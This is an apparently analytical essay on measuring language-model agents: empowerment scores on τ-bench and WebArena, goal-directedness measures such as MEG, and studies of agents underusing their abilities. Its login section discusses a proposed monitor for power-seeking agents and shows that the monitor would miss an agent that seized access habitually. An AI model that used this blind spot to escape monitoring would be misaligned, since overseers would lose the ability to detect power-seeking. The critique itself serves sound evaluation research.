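*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests while following a company's rules. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can call software tools to look up or change records. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks.

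On the 50 airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.71 for the 7-billion and 0.74 for the 32-billion. The models ranked in the same order by discounted reward, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

On the 115 retail tasks, the relationship reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and got different error messages back. Suppose a model picks at random among eight tools that don't exist, and each error message repeats the tool's name. The call then carries 3 bits of information about the next message, even though it changes no customer's order. Song and colleagues argue that the relationship reversed because all three models did so poorly, with pass rates of only 3% to 7%. They present the airline result as the normal case and the retail result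 as a limit on where the measure applies.

The airline result may have the same problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the correct response to some τ-bench requests is to leave the database unchanged, such as when the rules don't allow a refund. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The Qwen models all did worse than that on the airline tasks, passing 28% to 34%.

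Results from stronger models also show how poorly the airline pass rate reflects ability. On 50 tasks from the same public set, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found pass rates of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. These models ran with different software from Qwen, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to handle airline customers better than o3. Discounting may add to the problem, because an agent earns more by ending a no-change task immediately than by first looking into the request.

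### Is it better than counting variety?

Computing the entropy of an agent's actions is much simpler than training EELMA, so the extra work is worthwhile only if EELMA predicts reward better. Song and colleagues compared rank correlations with discounted reward across all the models and domains:

| Statistic | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
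| Entropy of visited states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Unique-state ratio | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Effective empowerment ranks first in both columns. On τ-bench, the entropies have the wrong sign because the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. Matusch and colleagues found the opposite pattern in video games, where the entropy of the images an agent saw tracked reward better than empowerment did. The difference makes sense if an agent usually needs skill to see new screens in a game but not to see new error messages.

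Still, the evidence is weak. With 16 independent points, unrelated quantities would have a rank correlation of at least 0.39 in either direction about one time in seven. These points aren't independent, since they come from only four models and four domains. A result as strong as the τ-bench figure would arise by chance about as often, and the unique-state ratio does almost as well on τ-bench.

Pooling the two τ-bench domains also raises the correlation. If every airline score were above every retail score in both reward and effective empowerment, the rank correlation would be 0.77 even if the two measures ranked the retail models in opposite orders. Much of the 0.71 therefore seems to come from the gap between the domains, although an evaluator usually wants to compare agents within a domain. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench correlations descriptive for the related reason that the pool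 combines a success with a failure.

### Spotting a login

Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for important moments within a run. Averaging f − g over an action's outcomes gives a score for that action, so a monitor could flag actions that greatly change what the agent can go on to do. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task.

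GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

| What GPT-4o typed | Number of actions | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

The difference between valid and invalid passwords was statistically significant, but the difference for usernames was not. The password result is promising because the estimator had no information about which passwords were correct or whether logging in mattered. Song and colleagues suggest using the estimator to screen for power-seeking, such as an agent taking over administrator privileges.

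But the true average can't be below zero, so the −0.152 must be an error, and it is nearly as large as the 0.210 for valid passwords. The test also compared successful logins with failed ones instead of with the ordinary clicks in the same runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise. The agent needed to log in to do its job, and the prompt printed in the paper gives the address of the page with the passwords, so the login wasn't an unexpected attempt to gain power.

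The score also misses habitual actions, because it compares each action with what the agent usually does in the same state. Suppose that typing the right password always opens the administration pages and nothing else does. If the agent types it on one run in ten, the action scores 3.3 bits. At three runs in four it scores 0.42 bits, and at 99 runs in 100 it scores 0.01. The score would therefore not flag an agent that logged in every time. This may be why valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords, even though the password opens the pages. Once the agent has typed the right username, its next move may be fairly predictable.

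A monitor like this is better suited to catching rare intrusions than habits. To catch habits, it would have to compare an agent's action with what other agents do in the same state, or with what the agent could have done instead.

### Evidence from newer agents

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so all the agents in these tests are old by late 2026. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 94% for Gemini 3 Flash in nearly every setting on a corrected version of τ-bench's successor. The retail reversal might disappear with agents this capable, but no one appears to have repeated the EELMA experiments with them.

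Studies of newer agents support the finding that variety is a poor sign of success. *DeployBench* (2026) asked agents to get published research software running. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest runs, at about 58 steps, but GPT-5.3-Codex did better with 44.5. The number of actions also depended on the unit counted. Grok 4.20 issued only 10.4 commands per task, but those commands contained 115 operations chained together.

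*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes tracking the entropy of an agent's tool choices to describe its behaviour rather than grade it. A low value may indicate sensible specialisation, and a high value may mean either broad exploration or an inability to find the right tool. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about single steps. A high-entropy step can be safe if several actions would work equally well, while an agent can be confidently wrong at a step with low entropy.

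Mutual information has done better than entropy in at least one other setting. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents by trial and error on puzzles and other tasks. Some of the agents developed *template collapse*, in which their reasoning looks varied but is much the same whatever the problem. To detect it, the researchers estimated mutual information by checking how well they could tell which problem had prompted a piece of reasoning. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success across training runs, while entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The estimate also fell before performance did.

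However, it measures how much the agent's reasoning depends on its input, so it is closer to plasticity than to empowerment. Also, most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, which is no newer than the models Song and colleagues tested.

The embeddings themselves contain a lot of information about whether a run succeeded. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini 50 times on each task in three benchmarks, including τ-bench's successor. They embedded the models' actions and observations, then trained classifiers to separate successful runs from failed ones. Given one run of each kind, the best classifier ranked the successful one higher in up to 95% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On a medical benchmark, the best results were between 78% and 87%.

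This result is much stronger than any shown for EELMA, but the classifiers need labelled examples of success and failure on the same task. One version needed only two of each to match simpler classifiers that had eight. EELMA doesn't need those labels, but it is much less accurate. Gill and colleagues predict the outcome of a single run, while EELMA scores an agent across many, so the two methods aren't direct competitors.

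Other researchers have used empowerment to study or train language models, but not to grade them. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than people, though o1 did better. People balanced uncertainty with empowerment when choosing what to combine, while those models relied mainly on uncertainty. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) aims to produce a coding assistant that increases the human programmer's empowerment. MacDonald (2026), in *Epistemic Empowerment and Belief Curvature in LLM Agents*, proposes a version of empowerment that applies to a model's beliefs instead of its surroundings.

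The closest work on estimation concerns agents that don't use language models. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game. Entropy rose quickly then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising as players progressed. This suggests that empowerment could still tell experienced players apart when entropy no longer can.

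*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the capacity version in a faster edition of Crafter by training an agent to carry out many distinguishable skills from each state. The paper counted only changes to the items the agent carried, to exclude control over things that don't matter. An evaluator using EELMA on τ-bench could similarly count only changes to the database. Invented tool calls would then add nothing to the score, but an agent that cancelled customers' flights at random would still score well.

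## Testing for goals

Counting the futures an agent can reach doesn't show what it is trying to bring about. An agent that cancels customers' flights at random has as much control over the airline's database as one that cancels only the flights customers ask it to, so an evaluator has to find out what each agent is trying to do to tell them apart. Similarly, an agent standing in the middle of a room with every exit open may be guarding the room, waiting for instructions or doing nothing in particular.

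Keeping options open widens the set of futures, while achieving a goal narrows it. A student with a broad education could still become a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer, and gives up much of that freedom by training as a doctor. Suppose an agent in a deterministic world can reach N final states, and m of them satisfy its goal. Then

$$\log_2 N=\log_2\frac{N}{m}+\log_2 m.$$

The left-hand side is the agent's empowerment. Achieving the goal uses up log2(N/m) bits of it and leaves log2 m bits for choosing among the states that satisfy the goal. Empowerment therefore limits how small a target the agent can hit, but it is the same whether or not the agent aims at anything. A drop in empowerment isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal either, since falling into a pit also lowers it.

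### How small a target the agent hits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures the narrowing directly. Rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and count those that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's *optimisation power* is

$$\text{OP}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

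In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores log2(8/2) = 2 bits. In the nine-cell room, an agent that carries its parcel to the correct corner scores log2(9/1) = 3.17 bits. An agent that stays in the centre scores zero if all the wrong cells are equally bad, because all nine cells are then at least as good as the centre. Unlike counting the agents' next cells, this measure ranks the two agents correctly.

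The measure also separates the agents when there are four doors and the target is chosen at random. An agent that walks to the target scores 2 bits every time, and one that always takes the door next to the target scores zero. An agent that picks a door at random scores 2 bits by luck a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.5 bits.

Counting outcomes assumes that they would all be equally likely without the agent. If they wouldn't be, the evaluator can instead use the probability of doing at least as well by default. From the centre of the nine-cell room, two random steps lead to the north-west corner with probability 2/25, so getting there scores 3.64 bits instead of the 3.17 it gets by counting outcomes. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but it is unclear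 how an evaluator should calculate how much harder. The score also doesn't measure effort, so an agent that tries every door until it finds the target scores the same as one that knew where to go.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint looks at robustness instead of improbability. Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even after a disturbance. A house under construction, together with its builders, is an optimising system because the builders would replace a wall that someone removed overnight. A satellite in orbit isn't one, since it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge.

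An observer can apply this definition without a list of the system's preferences, by watching where the system ends up. But a ball rolling into a valley also meets it. Flint treats the difference between the ball and an agent as partly a matter of degree. A robot moving the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, which gravity can't do. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers might give the robot a new target, but no comparable change would give the ball one. An evaluator can apply the barrier test to an agent by blocking its usual route and checking whether it still reaches the same place.

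Yudkowsky's measure depends on the agent's preferences, but any behaviour fits some goal, as with the broken thermostat. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that describing the goal and the agent's power must take less information than it saves in describing what happens. Attributing a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already a short description.

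### Predicting an agent from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a full measure from a similar idea, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It works as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function U, which scores the outcomes.
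2. Predict how an agent pursuing U would act at each level of success.
3. Find the level whose predictions best fit what the real agent does.
4. Subtract the fit of a uniformly random guess.

At most levels of success, many different policies would do equally well, so the observer has to choose one as the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. When the agent sees the full state, this is the *soft-optimal* policy:

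$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}.$$

Q is the utility to expect after an action. It takes into account that the agent's later choices will also be imperfect:

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=U(s)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\Big].$$

As in the model of a person by Myers and colleagues, the *rationality parameter* β runs from random choice at zero towards perfect play at high values. With k actions available at every step, the measure is

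$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log_2\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\frac1k\Big)\Big].$$

This soft-optimal policy has the same mathematical form as an occupancy agent's policy. But an occupancy agent seeks entropy, whereas in MEG the entropy is part of the observer's model and represents what the observer doesn't know. The agent can be deterministic, and the highest possible score goes to an agent that always takes the single best action.

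MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also predicts the cheese side with probability 0.8. The model's average log probability is −0.72 bits, compared with −1 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. At the best β, the model mouse gets as much cheese as the real mouse, so the search raises β while the model mouse gets less and lowers it while the model mouse gets more.

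Here are the scores for the agents with four doors, each measured against three possible goals:

| Agent | Goal: cell 3 (bits) | Goal: the named cell (bits) | Goal: the cell after the named one (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes door 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses a door at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the named target | 0 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Always takes the next door after the target's | 0 | 0.42 | 2 |

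Each of the three predictable agents scores 2 bits for the goal that describes it, and the random agent scores 0. Effective empowerment could not distinguish the agent that walks to the target from the one that always misses it. The 0.42 bits arise because β can be negative, which lets the model predict an agent that avoids an outcome. Knowing that an agent avoids one cell leaves three possible doors instead of four, and log2(4/3) is 0.42. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evaluator who dislikes this could put a minus sign on the score of any agent that does worse than chance.

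An evaluator who doesn't know what the agent might want can compute MEG by searching over many utility functions as well as over β and taking the best fit. The evaluator must choose which variables those functions may depend on. If they depend only on the final cell, the agent that walks to the named target scores zero because it ends up in each cell equally often, so the functions must also be able to depend on the instruction it received. But if they can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

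The score has several proven properties. It doesn't change when a utility function is multiplied by a nonzero number or has a constant added. It lies between zero, which a uniformly random policy always gets, and the sum of log2 k over all decisions, where k is the number of options at each decision. It is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. If an agent can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in how the agent acts towards the nearer outcomes that goal depends on.

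The score's upper limit grows with the number of decisions, so ten visits to the room with four doors can yield up to 20 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal, and a longer record can contain more evidence.

### Cliffs and cheese

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. They first made the agent take random actions with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG fell from 2.4 nats to almost zero for the true reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 nats for an unknown utility function.

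They then kept the agent's policy optimal and made the goal easier by adding squares to it:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for an unknown utility function (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies would do well, success is weaker evidence of trying. That fits the fall in the true-reward score as the goal grows from one square to three, but not the small rise at four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behavior better than the real one. This score is only a lower bound, because the search over utility functions uses a neural network and can stop at a local maximum. With one goal square, it came out lower than the true-reward score, although the search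 should have found a fit at least as good if the network could represent the true reward.

The most worrying result for an evaluator is that the true reward explains little of the agent's behaviour once the agent makes occasional mistakes. At ε = 0.1, some other utility function scores more than ten times as high, so the utility function that best predicts an agent may not be the one it is pursuing. The true reward probably scores low because a soft-optimal agent rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour.

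MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. The evaluator must be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be infeasible in large environments. A goal that depends on an unmeasured variable can go unnoticed. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so its behavior is indistinguishable from a random walk. MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness.

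Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If cell 3 is the only one with a red floor, an agent that always takes door 3 gets 2 bits each for "reach cell 3" and "reach a red floor". The evaluator can separate the two by painting a different floor red, but there will always be further descriptions to test. They also point out that the calculation becomes much harder with two mice, because each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

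### What is an option worth?

An evaluator who doesn't want to specify goals might hope to keep counting options instead. Welfare economists have worked out what this commits them to. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), asked when one set of options offers more freedom than another. They proposed three axioms:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same amount of freedom.
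2. Two different options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only transitive ranking of finite sets that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options. By axiom 1, {a} and {c} rank equally, so by axiom 3, adding b to both means that {a, b} and {b, c} rank equally. In the same way, {b} and {d} rank equally, so adding c to both means that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally. Repeating this shows that all sets of the same size rank equally, and by axiom 2, larger sets rank higher.

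In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations by how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. As a measure of how good a situation is, it therefore rates a single excellent option no higher than a single terrible one. A patient whose pharmacy stocks only one drug, which cures the disease, has 0 bits of empowerment, but would have 4 bits if the pharmacy stocked 16 distinguishable placebos and no cure.

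Amartya Sen made this objection in replies published in 1990 and 1991, arguing that three options a person considers bad, awful and gruesome don't offer as much freedom as three they consider good, excellent and superb. One response is that freedom and welfare are different, and the patient with 16 placebos is freer but worse off. This position is consistent, but it means abandoning the count as a sign of how well an agent can do.

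Pattanaik and Xu themselves had doubts about the third axiom. Under the first axiom, a train and a blue car offer equal freedom when each is the only option. If a red car is added to each, the third axiom implies that "train or red car" offers the same freedom as "blue car or red car", although the first pair offers more of a choice. Similarly, two differently worded error messages offer an artificial agent little choice.

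In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting only the options in a set that some reasonable person might consider the best available. Adding a useless option to a good set then doesn't raise its score. But if everyone ranks Sen's six options in the same order, only "bad" counts in one set and only "superb" in the other, so the two sets still get the same score.

Kenneth Arrow (1995) suggested valuing a set of options by how good the best one is likely to be for someone who doesn't yet know their future preferences. POWER has this form, with random reward functions in place of uncertain preferences. It handles the placebos correctly if most of those reward functions favour a cure. This approach seems the best of the proposals for evaluating agents, although someone still has to choose the distribution of reward functions.

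### Does an occupancy agent want food?

In the four rooms, the occupancy agent went almost straight to food when its energy was low, though it received no reward for eating. A simplified version shows how MEG would score this behaviour. An agent has four actions, one of which always leads towards food. On nine steps out of ten it has plenty of energy, all four actions are equally safe, and it picks one at random. On the remaining step it is about to starve, and it takes the action that leads towards food.

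Overall, the agent moves towards food 32.5% of the time. If the evaluator's utility function rewards moving towards food regardless of hunger, MEG is only 0.02 bits per step. A utility function that rewards staying alive predicts random choices when nothing is at stake and the right choice when the agent is starving. With this function, MEG is 0.2 bits per step, ten times higher, which suggests that the agent seeks food only as a means of staying alive.

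The agent doesn't maximise survival either. Suppose it can enter a cell where it will live forever but have only one action, or a room where it will have four actions for one step and then die. If only action entropy counts towards its score and γ = 0.9, the cell scores 0 and the room scores 0.9 × ln 4 = 1.25. The agent therefore chooses the fatal room with odds of 3.5 to 1, whereas an agent that maximised survival would choose the cell. In the published experiments, staying alive usually kept many actions available, so the two aims led to similar behaviour.

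The result also depends on which policy counts as random. MEG compares an agent with one that picks each action with equal probability. That is the most random policy possible if every state has the same number of actions. But in the occupancy simulations, death leaves only one action, so the policy with the most entropy over a long run avoids dying. An evaluator who used that policy as the baseline would find almost no evidence of a goal in a far-sighted occupancy agent, and would treat its survival as a side effect of varied behaviour.

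### Do language models use their full abilities?

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may not have tried hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They use "goal-directedness" in a different sense from MacDermott and colleagues, for a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

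$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

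Two blocks picked at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has, although its choices might look nearly random and so have a low MEG.

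In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of equal height, build the towers while some actions went wrong, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

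The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order mostly held for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed below its estimated ability.

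The method assumes that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model is equally careless on both, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low goal-directedness score may reflect a competing goal, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, and skipping measurements helps it do that.

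*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in newer agents by asking them to collect a fixed number of distinct, valid items from software repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks when the target was 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when it was 100. The agents could find items, so their difficulty was in keeping track of verified progress and not stopping early.

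### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a series of mazes with a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

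The key opened nothing, and the prompt described the whole maze, so the model gained no options by going for the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who knew only that keys usually open doors might instead conclude that it was keeping its options open. The experiment shows why an evaluator should remove the usual benefit of an action before deciding what the action is for.

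They also examined whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the maze. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have resulted from an inaccurate representation of the maze.

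However, the maps are only a rough guide to the model's beliefs. They got about three-quarters of the cells right at best, and the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%). Several moves are often equally good, so some of the matches must be luck. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that these maps guide its behaviour.

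All these tests give the model a goal and then check how the model pursues it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. A model that pursues assigned goals well may therefore behave quite differently when it chooses its own.

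## Testing for competence

An agent can try its hardest to reach a goal and still be bad at reaching it. Counting the futures open to an agent could replace testing it on a list of tasks if the agents with the highest counts also succeeded at their goals. But several kinds of skill leave the count unchanged or lower it.

### Where the foresight comes from

In his TEDx talk *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross (2013) called F = T∇S "probably the closest equivalent to an E = mc² for intelligence". The talk included a video (transcribed by Amara) about Entropica, software that he and Freer built around the formula. The narrator says Entropica passed animal intelligence tests, played games and earned money from stocks, all without instructions. The money came from a simulated stock whose price moved up and down within a range, so buying low and selling high was bound to make a profit.

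But an agent can keep its futures open only if it can predict them, which takes an accurate model of the world and a way to search that model in time to act. Inside Science reports that the theory requires a system to predict future histories very quickly. Explaining how an animal uses a tool is largely a matter of explaining how it foresees what the tool will do, and the theory takes that foresight for granted. If the agent in the nine-cell room has a map that shows the pit in the north-west corner instead of the south-east, it can follow the principle perfectly and still walk into the pit.

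This objection would hold even if Kappen were wrong and the force existed. Philip Ball (2013), a science writer sympathetic to the idea, noted that the researchers "just imposed" the force on their particles. The researchers suggest that evolution might favour objects that can reach more possible futures. That could explain why foresight spreads once it exists, but not how foresight works.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the theory in *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (New Yorker, 6 May 2013). They objected that the physics was made up, since real particles don't look ahead, and they took Wissner-Gross to be claiming to explain human and animal intelligence. Davis attributed the disagreement partly to a difference between disciplines. In his view, physicists may like a short equation that produces something like intelligence, but psychologists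 and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony".

Ball (2013) quoted that message in *Stuck in the middle again* and replied that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law. But he also withdrew part of an earlier protest against the article. He thought the published paper was modest, but that the Entropica video was "rather over the top" and gave little evidence for its claims. He concluded that the work was "an interesting bit of exploratory physics".

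Ball's defence seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about foresight. That complaint is a stronger objection to causal path entropy as an explanation than as a measure. An evaluator who computes the entropy from outside supplies the model and the search, so the agent needs neither. The problem is that the agent's own model and search then don't affect the result.

### Skill without control

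*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing at random wins a third of the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and a good player will notice and switch to guessing two.

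Guesses in this game don't affect how the coins land, so skill consists entirely of knowing about the coins, and every player's empowerment over them is zero. If the state also records the winnings, guesses do affect it, but empowerment is still the same for every player. Effective empowerment does depend on the player, but it is higher for the random guesser than for the one who always guesses one head.

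In some versions of the calculation, knowledge does raise the count. *Active Inference* describes a maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that shows where the cheese is, and it can never leave an arm once it has entered. At the start, left and right each lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one action. Looking at the cue is the second, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. Once it has seen the cue, its three actions have three predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

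The increase disappears if the state includes the hidden fact, as with the fan that might be wired backwards. The agent then has 1.58 bits before it looks at the cue, even though it would still enter the wrong arm half the time. Adding detail to the observations can also hide the increase. The standard software version of the maze also reports the agent's position, which puts empowerment at its maximum from the start. The researchers therefore built a simpler version for their example. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

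### Giving up options to win

After looking at the cue, a competent agent enters the arm with the cheese. Its empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to zero because it can never leave that arm. An agent that stays at the cue keeps its 1.58 bits of empowerment but doesn't get the cheese.

Chess players do the same thing when they sacrifice a piece. Suppose White has a king on h1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6, while Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and White has 32 legal moves, or 5 bits of choice. White moves the queen to g8, giving check. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards it, so the rook has to. White now has only 7 legal moves (2.81 bits), but one of them, knight to f7, is checkmate. Black's own rook and pawns block every square the king could escape to.

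The sacrifice still looks bad if we subtract the opponent's moves, as Hibbard did in Othello. Before the sacrifice, White has 16 more moves than Black would have if it were Black's turn. After the rook takes the queen, White has 2 fewer than Black would.

Giving up options isn't a sign of skill in itself. A beginner who carelessly leaves White's queen where Black can take it also loses most of White's moves. An evaluator has to know that the aim is checkmate to tell the sacrifice from the blunder.

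Wissner-Gross answers part of this in the talk by explaining goal-seeking as the result of a long-term drive for freedom of action. People go through a narrow tunnel to reach the many places beyond it, and investors tie up their money now to have more later. With a long enough horizon, a count of futures would favour both decisions. But there are no further options in the game after checkmate, or in the maze after reaching the cheese. An evaluator could extend the state to include what the winner does with the prize money, but would then need a model of the winner's life to score a chess move. The evaluator could also make almost any sacrifice look like option-seeking by choosing a suitable state and horizon.

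Counting only the options that fit an agent's preferences doesn't help either. *Active Inference* gives an example from Daniel Polani, one of empowerment's inventors, in which a footballer facing an open goal could kick the ball anywhere but has only one sensible option if they want to score. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants the cheese has zero empowerment throughout the maze, even though it does everything right.

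### Learning and planning

Legg and Hutter compare two agents that can earn between 0 and 1 in each round of a task. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, earns 0.2 per round on average, and then earns 1 in every later round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer takes the lead after round 640.

Each agent could reach the same number of states throughout, so that number doesn't show which one learns faster or ends up with the better method. Effective empowerment may well be highest while the explorer is still trying different actions and fall once it has settled on the best one.

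Legg and Hutter want to measure how quickly an agent adapts, given the constraints of the problem, because they see speed of learning as central to intelligence. An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, and one that solves it eventually may have tried a vast number of solutions.

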